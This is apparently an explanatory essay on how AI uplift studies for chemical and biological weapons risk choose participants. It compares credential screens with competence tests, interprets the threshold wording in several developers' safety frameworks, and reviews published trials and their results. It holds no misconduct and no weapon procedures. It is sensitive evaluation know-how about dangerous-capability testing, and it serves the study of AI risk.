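# Credentials or competence tests: how to screen participants for AI uplift studies

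## Why uplift studies need stand-ins for threat actors

An AI uplift study measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use ordinary internet resources, such as search engines, online textbooks and instructional videos. The other group can use the same resources plus the model. Both groups attempt the same task, and the difference between their results is the uplift.

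Uplift studies take their method from medicine, where randomised trials compare patients who get a drug with patients who do not. Researchers have since used it to study how AI affects the work of programmers, lawyers and customer-service staff. AI developers also run uplift studies to find out whether a new model would help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers cannot recruit the threat actors who matter most in these studies, so other participants have to stand in for them.

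*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, lists conflicting uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American think-tank, count any gain in human performance as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harm by bad actors. OpenAI has used the word for changes between model versions, without comparing human performance. Here, uplift means a change in human performance, which can be zero or negative.

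### Two ways to state the result

Suppose 100 people attempt a task with the internet alone and 10 succeed. Another 100 attempt it with the model and 25 succeed. The point uplift is the success rate with the model minus the rate without it, or 25% − 10% = 15 percentage points. The uplift ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or 25% / 10% = 2.5.

Now suppose the numbers had been 60 and 75. The uplift is still 15 points, but the ratio has dropped to 1.25. This could happen with the same task and the same model if the researchers had recruited more skilled people.

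*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading chatbots, then left them to work without guidance for eight weeks. In an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the people who ran the trial says the question was whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks that would otherwise be beyond them.

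On one task, growing cells and keeping them alive, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That is a point uplift of 13.5 percentage points and an uplift ratio of 1.25, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. On the trial's main measure, completing three core tasks, the chatbot group did slightly worse, with four people succeeding (5.2%) compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the uplift ratio of 0.79 is not very informative.

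Every uplift figure also depends on what the comparison group could use. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run uplift studies and heard that some studies limited the comparison group to basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which a developer tested whether its model helped novices more than Kimi K3, a rival model. That comparison can help in judging how much one more release would add to the risk, but its result isn't directly comparable to uplift relative to internet access.

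*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding a condition in which the model does the task alone. This helps researchers decide how much participants' backgrounds matter. If the model produces a near-complete solution by itself and participants only copy it, careful screening makes little difference.

There is some evidence that the person using a model can add to or lose a good deal of its performance. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on a test of virology troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, novices with chatbots scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. These scores come from different studies and probably from different models, so the gap between novices with chatbots and models alone is a rough estimate. But if the gap is close to that size, novices fail to get much of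 what a model can do, and a study's results depend heavily on which novices the researchers pick.

### Why the thresholds describe a person

Developers run these studies largely because of their own safety frameworks, which are published policies in which a company names dangerous capabilities and commits to safeguards once a model reaches them. For chemical and biological weapons, the threshold typically depends on what the model enables a certain kind of person to do. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared the frameworks of Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They concluded that the frameworks mostly concern non-experts, though the wording differs between companies.

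According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people with a motive for a biological attack rarely have the deep expertise and resources to carry one out. If a model supplies the expertise, this barrier to an attack weakens. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because, as Hindustan Times reports, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

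Novices are only one kind of actor, however. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone individuals, organised groups, insiders and states, and predicts that uplift will differ among them. A lone individual mostly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but is still limited by their own hands-on skill. A state programme may gain little relative to what it can already do, yet a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms. A model's uplift therefore has a separate value for each kind of user, and a study of one kind measures only that value.

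The choice of actor affects what counts as success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) considers a low-skilled person working alone with limited resources. For that person, uplift might mean completing the work with poor supplies and no new equipment. A study of a well-funded team would need a different measure.

### Which traits a stand-in has to share

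An uplift study is meant to produce evidence about its target population, the people described by a framework's threshold. In a weapons study, almost none of them will enrol. People who plan mass murder are very few and have strong reasons to hide, and no ethics board would approve giving them an unrestricted model even if they came forward. As Paskov and colleagues explain, researchers instead recruit students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries.

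A stand-in cannot match an attacker in everything, so researchers have to decide which traits matter and which of those they can supply themselves. Resources are the easiest to supply because researchers control the study's budget, equipment and hours. Skill with AI tools is somewhat harder. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected someone who had never used generative AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Hong and colleagues addressed this by giving every participant four hours of chatbot training before random assignment.

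Motive is even harder to reproduce in a stand-in. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a written profile of a person to imagine being. That may help someone plan from another point of view, but it surely does not give them the persistence of a person who has wanted something for years. Money is an imperfect substitute for that persistence.

Baseline competence is how well a person can do the relevant task before getting the model. Researchers cannot make a trained biologist forget her training for the length of a study. They could teach a beginner, but then they would be studying someone who had just taken a course. They therefore control baseline competence mostly by choosing whom to admit.

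They have two main ways to choose:

- A **credential screen** is an eligibility rule based on degrees, courses, job titles or recorded experience.
- A **competence screen** is an eligibility rule based on a score in a knowledge or skill test that applicants take before the study.

Either kind of screen can set a minimum level of background or skill for participants (an eligibility floor) and a maximum (an eligibility ceiling). Hong and colleagues set only a ceiling on biology background, allowing no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. This is a credential screen because it relies on participants' past experience rather than a test of their skill. It still allowed a good deal of classroom knowledge, and half of the participants came from biological science fields.

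Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of expertise. For biology, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science, but could not have finished a major or minor in the field or have equivalent experience. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered and filled in a survey about their degrees and coursework. Staff checked every registrant by hand, and the study ended with 527 participants across four weapon domains.

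The argument for requiring some technical education is that people with none could not act on a model's guidance, so testing them would reveal little about the risk. This is plausible for older models, but it assumes part of what an uplift study is meant to test. A model that teaches well enough might help complete beginners get further than expected, and a study that excludes them would not detect this.

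They give two reasons for the ceiling. First, the frameworks concern people who could not otherwise pose a threat, so experts are the wrong people to study. That seems right. Second, including experts would mix their existing ability with the model's contribution and inflate the measured effect. This is less convincing. If researchers assign people at random, experts land in both groups, and their existing ability raises both success rates without by itself widening the gap.

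### Comparable groups and representative participants

That second argument conflates internal validity with external validity. Internal validity here depends on whether the participants with the model are comparable to those without it, while external validity depends on whether the participants as a whole resemble the target population.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable. If chance decides who gets the model, then talent, patience and prior knowledge of chemistry should be spread about evenly across the two groups, and so should traits that nobody thought to measure. Researchers can then attribute a difference in results to the model. In the study by Hong and colleagues, an independent statistician randomly assigned participants, and the two groups were well balanced on the characteristics that the team recorded.

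In a small trial, chance can leave the groups poorly matched, and a single unusual result can change the outcome. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cites its small sample and one significant outlier as reasons for a cautious conclusion. People in the comparison group may also secretly use a chatbot. Four of the 76 internet-only participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues admitted to occasional use, although excluding them changed none of the conclusions. These are problems with carrying out the comparison, and researchers can address them with larger samples and closer monitoring.

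Randomisation does not make a study's results apply to threat actors. A flawless trial might randomly give 500 of 1,000 microbiology professors access to a model. The two groups would otherwise be nearly identical, so the trial would yield a precise estimate of what the model does for microbiology professors. It would not show what the model does for an angry man with one college course. Recruiting another 10,000 professors would not solve this problem, though it would make the estimate more precise.

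Researchers can bring a study's results closer to those expected for the target population only by choosing suitable participants or adjusting the results afterwards. Adjustment means using a measurement taken before the study, such as a test score, to report results separately for different kinds of participant or to give some of them more weight. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate reporting by user group and level of expertise. Adjustment works only if the study includes enough of the right people. If a study enrolled no beginners, researchers cannot use weighting to estimate beginners' uplift unless they assume that beginners respond to the model as everyone else does.

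The question is hard to settle even in careful work, such as the trial by Hong and colleagues. The participants were mostly undergraduates (81%) from the Boston area who could spend four hours a day, five days a week, in a laboratory for a whole summer. They counted as novices under the study's rule. Random assignment cannot show whether they learn like the people the frameworks describe, so that remains a matter of judgement.

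### Two applicants

Two hypothetical people apply to a biology uplift study. One earned a biology degree twelve years ago and went straight into insurance. She remembers some vocabulary but has forgotten her laboratory skills and would fail a basic practical test. The other has no degree, but he has spent his evenings for the past four years in a community laboratory, where he taught himself to grow cultures and work out why they die.

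If researchers want novices, excluding anyone who has completed a biology degree rejects the graduate who would fail a practical test and admits the hobbyist who has no degree but would pass. Excluding anyone who passes the test does the reverse. The credential screen might also catch the hobbyist if it asks about recreational experience, provided he mentions it and someone judges it equivalent to formal study. If researchers want people with some background, requiring a degree admits the graduate and rejects the hobbyist, while requiring a pass on the practical test does the reverse.

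Which screen is wrong depends on whom the framework describes. If the target population is people who cannot yet do the laboratory work, the credential ceiling wrongly excludes the graduate, who belongs to that population, and wrongly admits the hobbyist, who does not. If the target population is people without formal training in biology, the competence ceiling wrongly admits the graduate and excludes the hobbyist.

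## What framework phrases ask of a participant

Whether the lapsed graduate or the hobbyist belongs in a study depends on how a framework describes its threat actor. These descriptions are short and mix words for a person's history with words for their ability. "Basic technical background", for example, can refer to credentials, meaning what someone has studied or worked at, or to competence, meaning what they can do. A transcript or CV can settle whether someone fits the phrase in the first sense, but it is only evidence that they fit it in the second.

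### The current wording

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), numbered 3.4 and in force since 8 July, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. For known types, a model crosses the threshold if it makes it much easier to obtain and use a potentially catastrophic weapon for people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

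A model meets the threshold for novel weapons if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits such projects. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to finish work that would otherwise need one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, it suggests there are "hundreds" of these specialists and gives, as an example of a well-resourced team, a programme with millions of dollars and "support from recent PhD's from top-tier international programs".

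In the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry concerns meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating known threats. OpenAI explains "novice" in brackets as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces the threshold.

The framework's novice wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still judged the model under the existing framework. The rewrite followed a concern about hacking rather than biology, so the novice wording may well survive. Still, researchers who design a study around it now may have to defend their results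 against different wording later.

In their comparison of frameworks, Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon describes the actor as a "non-subject matter expert" and Google DeepMind as "medium resourced". The second term describes the actor's means but does not specify education or skill. Meta's 2025 framework sorted actors by skill, from low to high, but Gupta and colleagues use a newer Meta document published in 2026.

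Neither Anthropic's weapons thresholds nor OpenAI's High threshold uses the phrase "relevant expertise", though it would fit much of what they describe. The closest wording is "relevant expert teams", which Anthropic used in 2025 to describe the staff of a state weapons programme.

### What changed in 2026

The words "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" also appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). At that time the threshold covered radiological and nuclear weapons too, and an appendix explained how to apply it. Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It would assume the attackers had funding and up to a year, but "no initial specialized expertise". Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

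The 2026 policy keeps the phrase's example of a degree but omits the appendix containing the 2025 explanation, which was the best evidence of what Anthropic meant. Study designers can still use that explanation as a guide, but Anthropic no longer presents it as part of the threshold.

The wording for more capable actors changed much more. In 2025 Anthropic was concerned with moderately resourced state programmes and defined the threshold as lifting a team with "skills equivalent to entry-level PhD biologists" to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons team. By April 2026, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example. Anthropic revised this threshold again in May "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its published version history (2026). That revision added the language about scarce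 expertise.

The newest threshold depends less on who the attackers are and more on which specialist they lack. An uplift study designed for it would recruit capable teams, and the most informative comparison might be between a team with the model and a team with a leading specialist. Checking that every participant has a PhD would not answer the main question of whether the team lacks the specialist's skill.

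Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It acknowledges that different parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. So in practice, whoever designs the study chooses between the two readings.

### Reading the phrases word by word

"Background" and "training" refer to a person's past. We would still say that someone who learned little from a training course had the training. "Expertise" refers to an ability, since an expert who could no longer do the work would have lost her expertise, whatever her CV listed. "Novice" is less clear because it can mean someone new to an activity or someone bad at it. The two usually go together, but not in a gifted beginner or an incompetent veteran.

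OpenAI uses the word "novice", which suggests limited ability, but its explanation in brackets, "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", concerns a person's history. Taken literally, the explanation would include a professor of microbiology, who has that background and much more. OpenAI obviously means "novice" to exclude her, so the bracketed words can only set a minimum background.

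Anthropic's phrase introduces an undergraduate STEM degree with "e.g.", so the degree is an example of a basic technical background rather than the definition of one. A laboratory technician who never went to university could also have such a background and fall within the threshold.

Anthropic gives undergraduate STEM degrees as an example of basic technical backgrounds. A person with a biology degree therefore has such a background, and it is hard to see how a study of Anthropic's threshold could exclude her for being too qualified. The screen that Gupta and colleagues built for Amazon excludes people who have completed a biology degree, so their results provide little evidence about one of the groups that Anthropic's example most plainly covers.

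"Technical" and "STEM" are broad. A computer scientist who has never worked in a laboratory has a STEM degree and, in the ordinary sense, a technical background. If these terms refer to credentials, she belongs to Anthropic's target population. OpenAI adds the word "relevant", which probably excludes her from a study of laboratory work, though her training might well count for a task done entirely on a computer. She could therefore be eligible under one company's threshold but not the other's, even if both used the same task.

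Anthropic may have wanted this breadth. An attacker with a physics or engineering degree is presumably used to reading technical documents and following a procedure, and a model might supply the biology. If the phrase refers to competence, the relevant competence is this general ability, which a test of biology knowledge would not measure.

"Resourced" doesn't specify a person's background or ability. A medium-resourced actor could be a wealthy beginner or a biologist with a modest grant. Money can also hire skilled people, and Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team includes PhDs. Researchers who use Google DeepMind's phrase can match the budget and equipment to it, but they have to decide for themselves how much biology participants should know.

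The readings compare as follows.

| Phrase | Credential reading | Competence reading | People on whom the readings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons: "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | People with a STEM degree or a similar record of study or work | People who can follow technical instructions and learn a procedure | Graduates who have forgotten their training; capable people with no formal record |
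| Anthropic, 2025: "skills equivalent to entry-level PhD biologists" | New PhDs in biology | Anyone who can do what a new PhD can do | Experienced technicians without a doctorate |
| Anthropic, novel weapons: "recent PhD's from top-tier international programs" | Recent doctorates from leading universities | People who can do research at that level | Industrial scientists without a doctorate; PhDs from an unrelated field |
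| OpenAI: "novice" actors with "a basic relevant technical background" | People with some study or work in a relevant field | People who know the basics but cannot do the task unaided | Self-taught hobbyists; lapsed graduates |
| Amazon: "non-subject matter expert" | People without a completed degree or equivalent experience in the field | People who cannot perform as a specialist would | Self-taught hobbyists; lapsed graduates |
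| Google DeepMind: "medium resourced" | Does not apply | Does not apply | None, because the phrase fits a person of any background |

Amazon's row does not show that Gupta and colleagues selected their sample by education and experience but described it in terms of ability. They define a non-subject matter expert as someone with "some, albeit minimal, technical education or training" in a relevant science, a definition based on credentials. Yet they call the people they left out "no-skill" and "medium- and high-skill" actors.

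The study set no minimum education for its nuclear part, because introductory courses in nuclear physics teach little that would help with the task. It did require a course for the biology part. If a single course in genetics or epidemiology also adds little practical ability, that requirement does little to select more capable participants.

### Hard cases

A woman with a PhD in physics may never have studied biology. If Anthropic's phrase refers to credentials, she has more than a basic technical background, though none of it is in the relevant field. Whether she fits the phrase depends on whether "basic" sets a minimum or describes a typical person. Under the Amazon study's rules, she could be too inexperienced for the biology part and too qualified for the radiological part.

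A competence reading doesn't settle the physicist's case either. She would probably score like a complete beginner on a test of laboratory technique. But she knows how to read a scientific paper and work out why an experiment failed, so she may gain far more from a model than a beginner with the same score. A pre-test of current skill alone would group her with that beginner, though the two are likely to respond quite differently. She is hard to classify under either reading because a threat actor with months to prepare can learn, and neither her degree nor her score directly measures how fast she learns.

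The graduate who left biology for insurance twelve years ago is an easier case. She has an undergraduate STEM degree, so she fits Anthropic's example if the phrase refers to credentials. If it refers to competence, the answer depends on whether a "basic" background means being able to work in a laboratory, which she no longer can, or being able to follow a technical explanation, which she probably still can. She might relearn what she has lost in much less than the year that Anthropic allowed in 2025.

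The hobbyist shows that "credential" can be read too narrowly. He has no degree, but his four years in a community laboratory are a technical background. The readings differ on him mainly at the upper limit, where he looks more skilled than his record suggests.

Teams are the most awkward case, and Anthropic's phrase explicitly covers "individuals or groups". A team of four might include one person with a biology PhD and three with no scientific education. Averaging their qualifications would make the team look moderately educated, which describes none of its members. If the phrase refers to competence, the team may be about as good as its best member at each step, provided the others listen to that person, but it may also be much worse. Testing the members individually cannot show how well they divide up work or whether anyone corrects the leader's mistakes.

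### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, is the best-known example of a team whose credentials poorly predicted its results. It had plenty of money and recruited university-trained scientists. A former biology graduate student from Kyoto University led its attempt to develop biological weapons. The group attempted several biological attacks, none of which is known to have killed anyone.

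For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues investigated the programme partly by interviewing imprisoned members. They attribute some of its difficulties to missing tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing a task and rarely write down. They also blame the group's hierarchy, which gave the scientists resources but distorted how they developed the weapons and judged their progress.

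Aum looks like the "moderately resourced expert-backed" team in Anthropic's April 2026 wording if "expert" refers to credentials, but it fell short of that description in biology if the word refers to competence. An uplift study that used similarly qualified scientists as stand-ins, and assumed they could already do the work, would have overestimated what such a group could do without a model. It might therefore have missed the help a model could give.

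This gives the competence reading only limited support. Aum's chemical programme also relied on university-trained scientists, and its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least twelve people. Scientists with degrees in chemistry and biology therefore had very different results within the same organisation. A skills test might not have predicted the biological failure either, because testing individual scientists would not have detected the effects of the hierarchy. One group is enough to establish that credentials sometimes mislead, but not how often.

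### The case for each reading

The best argument for the competence reading is the purpose of the thresholds. Companies worry that a model will supply an ability that an attacker lacks. How much it can supply depends on what the attacker can already do, and a diploma matters only as a sign of that. This argument fits the limits set by Gupta and colleagues, who justify both the minimum and the maximum in terms of ability.

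How these documents use degrees also supports it. When Anthropic wrote "skills equivalent to entry-level PhD biologists", the PhD indicated a level of skill, which someone without the degree could also have. Gupta and colleagues use degrees in the same way when they rate a model's instructions, describing "near expert" quality as equivalent to a PhD student or teaching assistant. The undergraduate degree in Anthropic's current phrase might also indicate a level of skill.

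The weakness of screening by competence is that none of the framework phrases comes with a test. "Basic" ability could mean passing a quiz on cell biology or keeping a culture alive for a week, and the two tests would select different people. A company would have to choose the test and the pass mark, and it could choose ones that produced a convenient sample. Outsiders could object only if they saw the test, which may be confidential in weapons research. By contrast, anyone can check a sample against a credential such as "undergraduate STEM degrees".

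The plain wording of "background" and "training" supports the credential reading. This reading also describes a group of people who can be counted, which a threshold may need. In 2025 Anthropic justified its threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds by saying that crossing it "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause such damage. Estimating that increase requires knowing how many people the phrase covers.

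Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 2 million people with a life-science degree, and a study finds that 1% of such people can complete a task with the internet alone and 3% can with a model. The number who can do the task then rises by 40,000, from 20,000 to 60,000. This calculation uses the point uplift, because an uplift ratio of 3 doesn't give a number of people by itself. If one in a million of those 40,000 wanted to carry out an attack, the expected number of newly capable attackers would be 0.04. This step assumes that people who want to attack are as able as everyone else with the same degree, which may be false.

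Suppose the researchers had instead recruited people who scored below 30 out of 100 on a laboratory test, and had again found an uplift of 2 percentage points. They would have no population figure to multiply it by, because nobody keeps a register of laboratory test scores the way governments and universities count degrees.

This is a strong practical argument, though I would not call it decisive.

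Researchers could give the test to a random sample of the public and estimate how many people score below 30, although this would be expensive for a practical test that needs a laboratory. Anthropic's figure of "hundreds" of world-leading specialists is also based on ability, though it is very rough.

The calculation with degrees can also go wrong if the participants don't resemble the people being counted. The 2 million people include many who graduated decades ago and have never used their training. If the study recruits graduates of all ages and careers, its average uplift already reflects this. If it recruits mostly current students, as the trial by Hong and colleagues did, multiplying the result by every degree-holder in the country could give a badly wrong number.

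Neither reading fits every phrase, or even the whole of one phrase. Three of the companies use words about history for the least that an actor has and words about ability for the most:

- Anthropic's example of a minimum is a STEM degree, and its 2025 maximum was "no initial specialized expertise".
- OpenAI's minimum is a relevant technical background, and its maximum is being a novice.
- Amazon's maximum is being a non-expert, and Gupta and colleagues add some technical education or training as the minimum.

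It therefore makes sense to read the minimum background in these phrases in terms of credentials and the maximum in terms of competence. Competence also suits Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which depends on whether a model can do a specialist's work. With Google DeepMind's phrase, researchers have to choose and justify a level of background themselves.

On this interpretation, the lapsed graduate belongs in a study of Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, because she has a technical background and no remaining expertise. The hobbyist also has a technical background, but he may be too skilled. Amazon's phrase would also cover the graduate, since nobody would now call her an expert in biology, but she would have been ineligible for the study by Gupta and colleagues because she had finished her degree.

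## Screening by degrees, coursework and work history

The graduate who went into insurance would have been excluded from the Amazon study soon after she filled in a registration form, without being asked to do any biology. Gupta and colleagues describe the whole screen in enough detail to follow.

### From invitation to group assignment

Researchers first choose a recruitment pool, which is everyone who might hear about the study. Gupta and colleagues chose professors and specialists they could reach through institutions, student and faculty mailing lists, and social media.

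Besides degrees and coursework, the registration survey asked about citizenship, age, military or organisational affiliation and experience with chatbots. Staff checked the answers and then assigned eligible people to the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear part of the study based on what they already seemed to know.

None of these steps measured participants' skills, and Gupta and colleagues describe no skill test. In an appendix, they mention a "calibration test" in the nuclear part, but they don't explain the term, and the remark is about the quality of finished plans.

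Finally, the team divided the people in each part into three groups. One group worked without the model, another with it, and a crossover group worked without it on the first day and with it on the second. The team tried to give every group a similar mix of chatbot experience but mentions no such effort for coursework. In an appendix table, the team calls the study a randomised trial, but it does not say how far the assignment to groups was random. If it was not random, one group could have ended up with more people close to finishing a degree.

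The final number of participants is slightly unclear. Gupta and colleagues report 527 "usable red teams" in one place and 527 participants in another. (A red team plays the attacker.) Participants wrote their plans individually, so both figures probably count the same people. But the group sizes in the results add up to 531, with no explanation for the extra four.

Gupta and colleagues invited about 7,000 people, and about 7.5% of them ended up in the study. They don't say how many of the rest failed the eligibility rule and how many lost interest, missed their session or handed in something unusable. The rule removes people with the wrong background, while dropping out probably removes people with less time or patience, even though neither is an eligibility criterion.

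### The limits in the Amazon study

Each part of the study had its own minimum and maximum.

| Part of the study | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One completed college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in chemistry or a related field, or equivalent professional or recreational experience |
| Biological | One completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | An unfinished major or minor in biology or a related life science, or equivalent professional or recreational experience |
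| Radiological | One completed college-level course covering radiation | An unfinished major or minor in physics or a related field that included courses in radiology, health physics or nuclear science |
| Nuclear | None | Two completed courses in nuclear science |

The biology limits allow a wide range of training. Advanced Placement classes, which are college-level courses taught in American high schools, count towards the minimum. An eighteen-year-old with one such class and a university student who had finished three years of a biology major, including laboratory courses, could therefore both qualify. A student who had taken only anatomy, nutrition and ecology would be ineligible because the rule does not count those subjects.

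The maximum also creates a sudden cut-off. A biology student with one exam left could take part in May, but if she passed it she would be ineligible in June, despite having learned almost nothing in between.

The same cut-off excludes the biology graduates whom Anthropic's threshold covers, but would still allow a physics graduate who once took a genetics course. So the study could include people with the kind of degree Anthropic names, as long as their degree was not in the subject being tested. Excluding biology graduates is a drawback because they are likely to find a model's biological advice easier to follow than physicists would.

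Gupta and colleagues doubt that people with no technical education could act on a model's guidance. They also argue that such people face too many obstacles, from reading chemical names to working at a bench, for even a highly capable model to add much risk. Adding a small group of people with no science courses would have shown whether the model could at least help them plan. The nuclear part of the study had no minimum and may have included such people, but its task was too different to answer that question for biology.

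The maximum rests partly on the claim that people of medium or high skill already know enough to plan or carry out an attack without help. This may be true of a specialist in the relevant field, but the rule applies the claim to anyone who has completed a biology major. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons suggests that even graduate training may not be enough.

### What the Amazon study found

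Participants wrote plans for a hypothetical attack but did no laboratory work. The first day's session lasted six hours, and on the second day the crossover group had four more hours to revise their plans with the model. Specialists scored each plan four to six times on both the science and the practical side, without knowing which plans had involved the model.

This design measures uplift in two ways. The first compares people who had the model from the start with everyone who planned without it on the first day, which shows how much the model helps someone write a plan. The second compares the crossover group's two versions, which shows how much the model helps someone improve a plan. But no group spent four more hours revising without the model, so some of any improvement between versions could have come from the extra time.

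Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if a score's improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range in both comparisons. Only the radiological part met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filter, and the new version no longer crossed the study's thresholds in a follow-up test. The biological and nuclear parts showed no material uplift. In the chemical part, the model improved existing plans on some practical measures but did not improve the science.

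The model may have been better at radiological questions, but the participants also differed. Staff placed people in each part according to their knowledge rather than at random. Everyone in the radiological part had taken a course that covered radiation, which the nuclear part did not require. A difference between subjects could therefore come from the model, the task or the people.

The specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of chemistry cases, 68% of radiological, 26% of nuclear and 19% of biology. Chemistry and radiology were almost equal, yet only radiology showed material uplift. Perhaps the internet was already good enough for the chemistry task, or perhaps the chemistry participants could not make use of good instruction. The survey collected coursework data, but Gupta and colleagues report results only by subject. Separate results for people with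 one course and people with a nearly finished major might have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Teams chosen by type of experience

RAND selected participants by work and research experience rather than by lists of courses. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), researchers role-played attackers in teams of three and spent up to 80 hours each over seven weeks writing plans. The suggested team had a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and someone with experience of language models. Twelve teams had this makeup. Four could use only the internet, and eight could also use one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023.

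Specialists scored the plans on a scale from 1 to 9. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the chatbot teams 3.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). With only 12 teams, the study would have missed an effect smaller than about one point in either direction.

Mouton and colleagues also added three teams with different kinds of experience, all of which had access to a chatbot. Two had operational experience but little background in biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, third from last and last among the 15 teams. The third team knew language models very well but had no biological or operational experience, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all.

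From this, Mouton and colleagues conclude that the make-up of a team probably mattered more than access to a chatbot. The best and worst of these three teams differed by about four points, while the average chatbot effect was 0.22. The conclusion is plausible, but three teams are weak evidence for it. None of them had an internet-only counterpart, so the study cannot show how much a chatbot helped or hindered people with those backgrounds. The top team also started late, and its plan was scored without the formal discussion among scorers, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With a similar reduction, it would have scored about 4.7, below the best of the standard teams (5.11) but still far above the other teams that worked on the same scenario.

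Mouton and colleagues credit this team's biology score mainly to its diligent reading of academic papers during the exercise. The team's skill with language models, which was the reason for including it, made little difference. On paper, its members had no biological experience, but they could evidently read and understand difficult biology. Screening only for biological experience would have grouped them with the two teams that did badly.

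These criteria also left wide variation among the standard teams, whose scores ran from 1.98 to 5.11. Differences in the teams' scenarios and tools must explain some of this. But "relevant biology experience" is a loose description, and people who fit it may have little in common. Mouton and colleagues suggest that future studies use more teams and standardise their skills better.

### Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience

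The pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, had only one background requirement: no experience of "wet" laboratory work. This means hands-on work with liquids, chemicals or living material. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that ten laboratory employees attempted a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five used the internet, and the other five used both the internet and an OpenAI reasoning model.

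Each group had five people. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the model group completed all three days. Everyone who failed could try again, and after two attempts the totals were three and four. A laboratory analysis then confirmed the intended product for two people in the internet group and three in the model group. The uplift was therefore 40 percentage points after one attempt and 20 points, or one person, after two.

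The researchers had hoped for a task that almost nobody could finish without the model, but most of the internet group eventually finished it. A specialist offered advice to anyone who was stuck, so the researchers warn against treating the success rate as a true baseline. The procedure may also have been too easy.

The choice of pool is another possible explanation. A national laboratory employs many physicists, chemists, engineers and programmers. A rule against wet-lab experience admits both a receptionist and a physicist who has never used a pipette, though the physicist's general scientific training may help her a good deal.

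Nobody outside the study can tell whether this happened, because the researchers call the pool diverse without reporting participants' degrees or jobs. They recommend that future studies record as many individual characteristics as ethics rules allow. They doubt that anyone could recruit a truly representative group for this kind of work, and expect most studies to use college students who are already motivated and familiar with AI.

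### How records mislead

Applicants supply most of the information in a credential screen themselves. Someone who wants to get in can invent a course to reach the minimum or omit one to stay below the maximum. Others will make honest mistakes, especially about what counts as "equivalent" recreational experience. Gupta and colleagues don't say how many evenings in a community laboratory equal half a biology major, so their staff must have used their own judgement.

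Transcripts are more useful for verifying the minimum than the maximum. A transcript can prove that an applicant passed cell biology, but not that she never studied it elsewhere or never worked in a laboratory. The maximum keeps experts out, so in a study of novices it is the most important part of the rule, but it is also the hardest to verify. Gupta and colleagues say that staff checked every registrant but don't say whether the staff asked for documents.

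Even when records are accurate, people with the same credentials can have very different experience. Genetics and epidemiology both count towards Amazon's biology minimum, but one student may have had weekly laboratory sessions in genetics while another passed epidemiology with statistics alone. Job titles are also ambiguous, since one laboratory technician may grow cells every day while another cleans equipment and orders supplies.

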